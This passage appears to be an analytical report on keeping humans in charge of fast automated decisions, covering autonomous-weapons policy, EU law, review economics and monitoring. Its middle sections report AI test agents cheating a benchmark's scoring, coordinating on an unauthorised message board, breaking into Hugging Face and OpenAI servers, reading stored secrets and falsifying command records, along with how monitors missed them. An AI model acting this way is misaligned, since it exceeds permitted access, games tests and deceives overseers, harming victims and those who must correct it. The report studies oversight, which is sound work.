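
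ARI's own evidence suggests that five seconds is too short. ARI argues that the difference between automatic and manual mode became meaningless when a Patriot crew had ten seconds or less, which should be even more true at five. A driver looking at a road also knows what a car is, while a radar operator sees a symbol that already reflects the computer's conclusion.

The rule would also miss many of the cases that motivate it. The exemption for urgent defence would probably cover the Patriot and the Phalanx. The officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target would have met the five-second minimum. Where the problem is the number of targets, a daily limit on how many one person may approve would do more, because the five-second minimum still allows 720 approvals an hour.

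The proposal would have a legal effect even if the extra seconds did little. Today an American commander need not justify leaving people out of a particular decision to fire. ARI's rule would make a human decision the default, and anyone who wanted to remove it would have to say so and give a reason. Some decisions that people would otherwise rubber-stamp would then be openly delegated to machines. ARI also wants the military to certify AI systems before buying them, with a document for each listing its known failures and the situations in which it should not be used.

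### What American policy requires

The main American policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. It doesn't ban such weapons or require a person in the loop for every use of force. According to a summary by the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, the design of these weapons must let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Those who use the weapons must follow the law of war, and the weapons must have performed well in realistic tests. Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them, with some exceptions.

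"Appropriate" is open to interpretation. A captain who switches a Phalanx to automatic has arguably exercised appropriate judgment for a gun that must react in five seconds. The same standard would apply to someone who takes 20 seconds to approve an attack on a person in his home, and the directive doesn't specify how many seconds are enough.

It may not even apply to that case, because software that proposes targets for a person to approve is not an autonomous weapon under the definition, however little the person does. CSIS argues that the definition should cover any software that can choose targets and direct an attack without further human intervention, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the attack. This would close part of the gap as such software becomes more independent. But the definition would still exclude software that waits for a click, so someone would also have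 to decide when a click counts as intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues more modestly for tighter definitions, on the grounds that people routinely confuse the existing categories.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum also directs the military to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

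Congress could make the current standard harder to remove. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not say what counts as human judgment. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds could therefore claim to meet the standard.

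Santoro's alternative, careful design followed by monitoring, also needs people, and the Pentagon has few of them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in October 2026 on the Pentagon's efforts to use AI responsibly. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April. The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some at an early stage. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

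The Pentagon is building a command to get autonomous weapons to the troops faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and to have it working at a basic level by 1 October. According to the memo, officials want new legal powers from Congress, but the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if no legislation passes.

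## How long people took to notice what AI agents had done

Monitoring limits harm only if someone learns of a problem while they can still act on it. Several incidents with AI agents in 2026 have enough known dates to estimate how long people took to notice them. In the best documented one, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

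### The Hugging Face intrusion

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a closed environment to contain them. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat the scoring instead, and that search led to the attack.

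OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack. The table gives times in UTC, mostly from OpenAI's report, and measures elapsed time from the first leak of Hugging Face's confidential data.

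| Time | Event | Time since the first leak |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from a Hugging Face server | 0 |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Agents share the stolen credentials on their message board | 26 minutes |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server | 11.5 hours |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | About 2 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 days |
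| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity on its own servers | 8.3 days |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin to stop the tests | 8.5 days |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | 9 days |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | 10 days |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner than OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI. According to SecurityBrief UK, a language model sorted the company's security signals and flagged the break-in. But Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible.

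OpenAI discovered its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face partly because its agents later attacked OpenAI's own servers and triggered an alert. On 17 July, two days before the alert, OpenAI did not suspect its agents and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. While investigating the attack on its servers, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

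In the five and a half hours between the alert and the response, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, on OpenAI's systems. One agent finished its assigned test task at 17:34, three minutes before staff began to stop the runs.

Part of the attack on Hugging Face ended without anyone deciding to end it. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. They think an outside process probably killed the runs, but they don't know why.

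### Four dates for each incident

In June agents also took over an OpenAI server that supplied them with software. That case has its own row in the next table. The other rows cover an AI agent that accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme; break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests; and a training run that OpenAI stopped after an incident on 20 September. A dash marks a missing date.

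| Incident | Action | Discovery | Containment | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as the victim | 11–13 July | By 13 July | 13 July | 16 July |
| Hugging Face, as seen from OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI's software server | From 26 June | First alert 27 June, full takeover recognised 5 July | 5 July | By 26 August |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August, day unknown | — | 10 September, to the Australian government |
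| Anthropic's tests | From April | — | — | 30 July |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | — | — | By 25 September |

Detection took about two days for Hugging Face and nine for OpenAI. For the Medicare portal it took between 44 and 74 days, a range that reflects uncertainty about the exact day in August. Anthropic disclosed its earliest incident three to four months after it happened, but without a discovery date, we can't tell how much of that time passed before anyone noticed. The September incident became public within five days.

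These lags probably make detection look faster than it is, because the table includes only incidents that somebody has noticed. If an agent did something similar in May and nobody has found out yet, the lag for that incident is still growing.

### How long the logs take to read

About 63,000 of the entries on the message board were messages rather than files. Wijk and colleagues quote messages of about seven to 40 words, if each piece of the run-together text counts as a word. At an average of 25 words, the messages would total almost 1.6 million words. One person reading 238 words a minute would need 110 hours to get through them, or nearly three working weeks. It would take 66 hours if the messages averaged 15 words, and 176 hours if they averaged 40.

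The agents wrote these messages in about 121 hours. One person reading without a break could just about have kept up on average, but not on 11 July, when traffic peaked. Four or five people working in shifts could have covered the board around the clock, a modest number for a company of OpenAI's size.

But they would first have had to know the board existed. It was among about 20 million entries in one part of the software server, and looking at each for a second would take one person almost three working years. The messages were also in a dense shorthand, and Wijk and colleagues found them difficult to interpret without a lot of context.

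The agents' full transcripts, which include their reasoning and actions, are far longer than the messages. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens long, one person would need 68,000 hours, or 34 working years, to read them all. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same tests, and these transcripts came only from the agents it had already connected with the board or the attack.

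Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents do most of the reading during six days at OpenAI's offices, using about $400,000 of computing credits. At $100 an hour, 68,000 hours of human reading would have cost $6.8 million. The researchers say a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI, but they are less confident in the result than they would be in a manual one. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them.

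The attack was slower than the volume of text suggests, and a person who already knew where to look could have followed much of it as it happened, unlike the trades at Knight Capital. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 July, when the agents were still working through other companies' systems, and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. The busiest day had 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

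### What caused the delays

Tempo mismatch in the strict sense causes a delay only when people are trying to judge the work and can't keep up. Much of OpenAI's delay had other causes.

On 27 June, about a day after agents had gained administrator rights on the software server, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. It continued for another eight days, until the agents used the server so heavily that it went offline. The alert had come quickly enough and responders understood much of what was happening, so the extra eight days resulted from a decision to let the agents continue.

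In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not know about the board or see why it mattered. Staff repaired the server and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

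From 8 to 19 July, the main problem seems to have been that nobody was monitoring the research tests. OpenAI already had programs that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it mostly used them on its internal coding agents. The volume of transcripts doesn't explain why the tests had no automated monitor. Nobody assigns people to read tens of thousands of transcripts, but a program could have done the first reading, as one did at Hugging Face, and passed on a few cases.

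Missing records slowed the investigation more than they slowed the discovery. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had been reset. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified the record of some commands. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to spot.

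Volume matters most after discovery, when people try to work out what happened. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion one day after the alert, but the two detailed reports came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended. Some of that time was spent negotiating access, writing and checking, but METR believes a full investigation could itself take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By then a company may have trained and tested another model, so its staff may be making decisions about the next system before they understand the previous one.

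The other incidents are harder to classify. In the Medicare case, reporting took 10 to 40 of the 84 days before the Australian government heard about the incident. More reviewers or a faster monitor would not have shortened that part. The dates don't show whether the volume of activity, missing logs or a lack of attention caused the earlier delay, and the same is true of Anthropic's incidents.

### Monitors that page a person

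OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and it wants to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The monitors check a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works, for problems such as deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to get round security.

OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. It pages someone at any hour for the most serious alerts. If the people paged can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to shut down whole categories of tests at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

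The rule about pausing may matter more than the speed. In June the staff let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they could let it continue only if they established that the alert was false, and the June alert was real. OpenAI also plans to specify which teams respond and who may decide to pause a run, which should help with warnings that stay inside one team.

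Responding within an hour would have prevented much of the damage in July. If a monitor had flagged the first leak as it happened, and staff had taken the full half-hour allowed by each target, they would have paused the agents at 05:38 on 11 July. By then the agents had already shared the stolen credentials, but they did not run a command on Hugging Face's servers until ten and a half hours later. The targets would be far too slow for an action that does its harm at once, and they count time only from when the monitor flags something.

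OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents stated their plans very explicitly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim about a case it had already studied closely, and it gives no rate of false alarms. If 20,000 agents are running and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them each day, staff get 20 false alarms a day, which may take ten hours to rule out. At one in 100, they get 200, which may take 100 hours. They would then have to pause many harmless runs or start dismissing alerts after a glance.

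Anthropic's monitor screens actions before an agent takes them, which avoids the delay in noticing the dangerous ones it detects. People still depend on a later alert, a victim's report or a search of the logs to discover any it wrongly allows.

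## Why organisations hand over decisions when rivals are faster

OpenAI can pause its agents while staff investigate an alert, but a pause is harder to justify when a rival's agents keep working. The rival may win customers in the meantime, so managers may drop human review even though they know it catches mistakes. If every organisation does this, all of them can end up worse off than if they had all kept human review, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

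### Two rivals

Suppose two firms use AI to write accounting software, and each can have its staff review the code or skip the review. If only one firm skips the review, it releases features sooner and takes profit *s* from its rival. Skipping the review also lets more errors through. On average, a firm's extra errors cost it *c* and cost its rival *x*, because customers lose trust in all accounting software. If both firms skip the review, neither is faster, and each loses an average of *c* + *x* from its own errors and its rival's.

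Let s be $5 million a year, c $2 million and x $1 million. The table compares each outcome with a year in which both firms review.

| Firm A | Firm B | A's result ($ million) | B's result ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Reviews | 0 | 0 |
| Skips | Reviews | +3 | −6 |
| Reviews | Skips | −6 | +3 |
| Skips | Skips | −3 | −3 |

If B reviews, A gains $3 million by skipping review. If B skips, A loses $3 million by skipping and $6 million by reviewing. Skipping changes a firm's result by s − c whatever its rival does, so a firm does better by skipping exactly when s exceeds c. Each firm then loses c + x, although neither would have lost anything if both had reviewed. The harm x doesn't affect either decision because the firm that causes it doesn't pay for it.

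Liability can remove the dilemma by raising c. Suppose each firm's errors also cost customers $4 million, and a law makes the firm compensate them. Then c rises to $6 million, skipping review makes a firm $1 million worse off whatever its rival does, and both firms review. But if customers can prove only half their losses, c rises to just $4 million. Both firms still skip it, and each now loses $5 million. Silent defects make this kind of failure likely, since customers can't sue over errors they haven't noticed.

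Without liability, the firms might still restrain each other, because they compete every year. Suppose each reviews only as long as the other does. A firm that starts skipping reviews gains $3 million a year until its rival finds out, then loses $3 million a year from then on. If it values next year's dollar at 90 cents, skipping loses money overall if the rival finds out within six years. Detection could take longer, because a rubber-stamped review looks much like a real one from outside. In an industry of 50 firms, the other 49 are unlikely to drop their own reviews to punish one.

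The gain from speed, s, varies a lot between fields. It is very large in high-frequency trading, where a firm that adds a millisecond of checking loses almost every race. In war, a faster strike may win the battle and still leave a country worse off. Managers have to guess s and may guess too high. If s is really $1 million and the cost of skipping review, c, is $2 million, a firm that skips review is making a mistake. Unlike a real dilemma, this is a problem the firm can fix alone, by measuring what speed brings in.

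### The costs of automating and checking

Catalini and colleagues explain why checking might become too expensive for firms. They rank tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. For the task at position i,

cost to automate = i ÷ K

where K combines computing power with reusable knowledge. A firm automates the task if this cost is below the wage w. Doubling K halves the cost of automating every task, so machines eventually do all of them more cheaply than people. For a person to check the result,

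cost to check = w × t ÷ S

where t is the time until the quality of the work becomes clear and S is the reviewers' stock of experience, which lets them judge sooner. People check the task if this cost is below B, the most the firm will pay.

Suppose w is $100 an hour, t is half an hour and S is 1. The check costs $50, and a firm with a budget of $80 pays for it. If the reviewers have half as much experience, the check costs $100 and the firm skips it, even though the task and the machine have not changed.

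The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples here are only illustrations.

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: drawing a picture | Runaway Risk Zone: writing a ten-year business strategy |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a leaking pipe | Pure Tacit Zone: leading a country through a new kind of crisis |

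More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top. A loss of human experience moves them from left to right.

Firms can still profit from work in the Runaway Risk Zone, because others bear part of the damage. Checking also produces tools and safety knowledge that competitors can use, so each firm has a reason to leave the checking to others. But in these equations, a firm that has to pay for failures spends more on checking as it runs more agents, because it has more to lose.

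Some of the conclusions follow from the equations. If K grows without limit, machines can do every task, but experience and budgets still limit how much people can check. In the model, people gain experience by working or practising and lose it at a steady rate, so their long-run experience equals the time they spend on work and practice divided by the rate of loss. If automation halves that time, experience eventually halves and each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop", because beginners no longer get the routine work that would have made them experts.

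Catalini and colleagues assume, but do not show, that computing power lowers the cost of every task without limit and that automation reduces the practical work people do. Their formula for the cost of checking is also questionable. If an investment takes three years to succeed or fail, the formula includes all three years in the cost, even if the expert spends only an hour reading the proposal. They justify this by saying that the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known. But one expert can be responsible for many investments at once, so the formula probably overstates the cost by a wide margin.

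The claim by Catalini and colleagues that firms cut checking to the minimum when they never pay for failures also depends on an extra assumption, that buyers pay as much for unchecked work as for checked work. In their full profit equation, revenue rises with the share of work that people can check, so firms have a reason to check even without liability. The shorter equation behind the claim leaves this revenue out. Catalini and colleagues do expect buyers to have trouble telling checked work from unchecked work, which is plausible for silent defects.

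Catalini and colleagues also sketch a race between two countries as a prisoner's dilemma, though they leave the full treatment of rivalry and liability to a later version of the paper. Each country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so each country cuts safety work to the minimum. But the formula for security subtracts nothing for accidents caused by a country's own AI. This is equivalent to setting c to zero in the two-firm model, so that any gain from speed is enough to start a race.

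### Does speed pay?

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much AI increases developers' software output. They studied more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

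The table shows the combined effect of adopting three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work while the developer watches; and agents that complete a task alone.

| Output | Multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

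Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They modelled each stage as combining the previous stage's output with human effort, and fitted the model to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, was 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. The fitted values imply that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if nothing else changed. Agents do better than the model predicts, probably because they also help at later stages.

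The estimates have some weaknesses. Developers may adopt a tool just before a busy period. Those who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, had a lasting 23% increase in commits, so a similar share of the AI effect could be due to timing. The effect on releases also varied, from about 29% for Claude Code to close to zero for the other two agent tools that the researchers measured separately. And the data cover public projects, not the software that companies write for their own use.

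Demirer and colleagues also found that Apple's app store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings for new apps in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

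Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps mostly don't reach users. But if the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. Those apps would be competing for an audience that hasn't grown, as in the two-firm model, where s is profit that one firm takes from another. So a firm may gain from releasing an app sooner even if users and the industry as a whole gain very little.

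The study can't show how much a firm would gain by skipping review, because in its model AI output has no value until a person has reviewed it. If review holds up releases, skipping it could bring a large gain even though writing code faster does not. At the company that set out to double its pull requests per engineer, approvals without comments grew much faster than reviews with comments. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers concluded that AI's effect on productivity depends on whether it eases the work in later stages. Better tools for reviewers could ease that work without letting more errors through.

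### Do people have to rubber-stamp or delegate?

When machines decide faster than people can review, people are limited to rubber-stamping or delegation only if four conditions hold: every item needs human judgment, review capacity is fixed, people can't sort items by risk, and they can't limit the inflow. Otherwise, they have other ways to relieve an overloaded queue, such as hiring reviewers or refusing work.

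A person must judge every item when the law requires it, or when only a person can say whether the result is what they wanted. In many other cases a program can check the result, as Lean does with proofs. Such checks work less well when harm takes years to appear. Catalini and colleagues give the example of thalidomide, a drug that chemists made before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

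Letting a program approve whatever passes a test is also delegation, but it is done openly and covers only what the test can settle. People can still judge the rest.

A ship's crew with five seconds to act cannot add review capacity, and a software team can add little within a week. Over several years, an organisation can train more reviewers or give them tools that reveal faults sooner. Catalini and colleagues expect this to be difficult. Reviewers' corrections become training data, which helps machines take over more work and so increases the volume that needs checking, an effect they call the "Codifier's Curse". Experienced reviewers may also cost more per check, even if they work faster. If a reviewer with twice the experience takes half as long but earns three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

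Some evidence suggests that beginners are getting less practice. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This doesn't show that the supply of experts has already fallen. Simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience, but Catalini and colleagues note that if people can simulate a task perfectly, they can also automate it.

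Sorting by risk makes a large difference when the risky items are recognisable. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 items, 20 of which contain a serious error, and reviewers have time for 100. If they choose at random, they will see about two of the 20. If they use a simple rule, for example checking all large payments and deletions first, and 16 of the 20 are among the first 100 items, they will see those 16, but the other four will still get through. Sorting fails when dangerous items look ordinary, or when harm comes from many items that are harmless by themselves, as in the flash crash.

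People can't limit the inflow when someone else controls it. A navy can't ask its enemy to fire fewer missiles, and a patent office can't easily turn applications away. But a company that runs its own agents decides how many to run. Catalini and colleagues propose a limit of this kind:

largest volume = acceptable failures ÷ (failure rate of unchecked work × share left unchecked)

A firm that accepts ten failures a month can leave 100 tasks unchecked if a tenth of unchecked tasks fail. If its staff check half of all tasks, it can run 200 tasks with 100 checks. Running 1,000 tasks within the same failure limit would take 900 checks, nine times as many. This assumes that a check catches every failure, so a cautious firm would set a lower limit.

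All four premises can hold when a missile is seconds away from a ship. The crew can then only approve without real judgment or let the gun fire within limits set earlier. For most work by AI agents, at least one premise fails. A firm can run fewer agents, though it may lose business to its rival. The firm is then under commercial pressure to hand over decisions, but it isn't forced to do so just because they arrive faster than people can review them, and liability can reduce the pressure.

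### Many small handovers

Organisations may also give up authority in small steps. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over society this way even if no AI system seizes power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition rewards each step, and by the time people object, they may have too little influence left to reverse the process.

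Reasonable steps can add up to a large change. Suppose a company lets software approve refunds of up to $50. After a year without trouble, the manager doubles the limit to $100, and managers keep doubling it each year. After ten years the limit is $51,200. Nobody would have agreed to that at the start, but each manager only compared the new limit with the previous one. By then the staff who used to judge large refunds may have left, so taking the decisions back would require hiring and training new people.

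Critics object that people who own reliable, obedient AI could ask it to warn them if they were losing influence and to help them stop it. They also point out that people can control institutions without working in them, as shareholders do. These are good reasons to doubt that the loss is inevitable. But a warning isn't enough if the people who receive it can't coordinate. In the two-rival model, both firms know exactly what will happen and still skip review. Shareholders depend on courts and governments to enforce their rights, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people's influence over governments to weaken too.

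People have taken authority back from machines after failures that everyone could see. American regulators introduced price bands after the flash crash, and the US Army told Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby after one shot down a British aircraft. If a company raises a refund limit every year without a scandal, nobody has an obvious occasion to lower it unless the company has decided in advance when to reconsider it.

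## Rules and designs that keep slow reviewers in charge

A company can decide in advance what a machine may do alone and what must wait for a person. Lawmakers can also set these limits, as the European Union has done for some uses of AI and some decisions about individuals.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or assist judges. Article 14 (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires makers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret or override its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

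They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak requirement, because people can know about a risk and still miss the errors. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* knew the automatic checks covered only basic functions but still let most silent defects through.

Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per reviewer. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt the police and border authorities from this requirement.

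Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the maker of a system must specify oversight measures, but the organisation that uses it has no clear duty to carry them out. That organisation must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear, but an employer could arguably comply by giving one trained person 5,000 applications a day to review. Gardhouse and colleagues also think Article 14 suits AI agents badly, because it assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse what it does.

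None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from EU governments. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 won't cover most of the machines that have so far acted faster than people could review them. The Act excludes weapons, and its list of high-risk uses does not mention share trading or programming.

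### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, is already in force. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even in these cases, people can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

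Giving people the right to object to an automated decision and have a person review it takes much less reviewing time than requiring a person to approve every decision. If a lender automatically decides 100,000 applications a month and 1% of applicants object, staff have 1,000 cases to review. But applicants can object only to errors they know about, and those who are wrongly approved for a loan rarely object.

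The word "solely" also seems to leave a loophole, since a firm could employ a clerk to approve whatever the machine recommends. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. A woman who was refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only a broad outline and said its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

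The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so the ban applies even if nobody complains.

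The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who always follows the machine. But it concerned two separate organisations, and the court did not decide what happens when a clerk approves a machine's output within one firm. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks use the scores. Proving the same elsewhere would require records of how often reviewers depart from the machine's advice. Those records could still mislead, because a reviewer who nearly always agrees with an accurate machine may be doing the job well. A more informative measure would be how often the reviewer rejects output known to be wrong.

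The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the proposal moves away from the general ban. An early draft from EU governments appeared to drop the change, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

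### Green's objection and a proposed repair

Ben Green thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms. For example, an agency can justify adopting a dubious fraud detector by saying that an official will sign off each case, then blame the official when the detector gets one wrong.

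Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a say before an agency could adopt the algorithm.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price share many of these doubts but would repair the duty. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they argue that lawmakers often add a person without saying what the person is for. The purpose may be to correct errors, take over when the machine fails, explain decisions, treat the people affected with dignity, or slow the process down. A person correcting errors needs time, information and the authority to overrule the machine, while a person hearing a claimant's side mainly needs to listen and be able to respond. They want lawmakers to name the role and regulate the person and machine as one system, drawing on experience with railways, nuclear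 reactors and medical devices.

The main disagreement is over what to do when nobody knows whether human oversight works. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until the agency has evidence that the oversight works. This seems right when the reviewer is there to catch errors, since a clearer job description doesn't give the reviewer more time. But Green's rule could delay an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would assist. An official who listens to a claimant may also do some good without catching any errors.

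### Limits set in advance

When a machine acts too fast for review, people can still decide beforehand what it may do, as they do with circuit breakers in financial markets. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose a similar limit for AI agents, called a "behavioral envelope". It specifies what a group of agents may do and where they must pause for a person. Separate software enforces it, so it doesn't rely on the agents' restraint. Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype shows that the mechanism can run, but not how much harm it would prevent.

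A limit on each action may achieve little when a machine acts often. An agent that may pay invoices of up to $1,000 and makes 600 payments an hour can lose $600,000 an hour. A daily limit on the total is safer, because then

largest loss = daily limit × detection lag in days

With a limit of $20,000 a day, the firm can lose $40,000 if it notices the problem after two days and $180,000 if it notices after nine days.

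But someone has to know in advance what to limit. Gardhouse and colleagues note that someone must also foresee and specify what triggers an automatic kill switch. An agent in a new situation may do damage that no one thought to measure. A spending limit, for example, won't stop an agent from e-mailing customers' medical records to the wrong people.

People can also limit the work that comes in for review. Naito proposes that patent offices, courts and journals estimate the load from features that a program can count, and cap the total load they admit. A cap on the number of submissions would treat a patent application with three claims and ten pages like one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty references. Applicants above the cap could still get in by waiting longer. In Naito's simulation, which used assumed growth rates, capping the load postponed overload by a median of three years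 compared with only strengthening review. The benefit mostly disappeared if the cap's effect wore off within about six years.

### Holding periods and undo

A holding period delays an action so that someone can cancel it, as when an e-mail program waits 30 seconds before sending a message. It works only if

time to notice + time to respond < holding period

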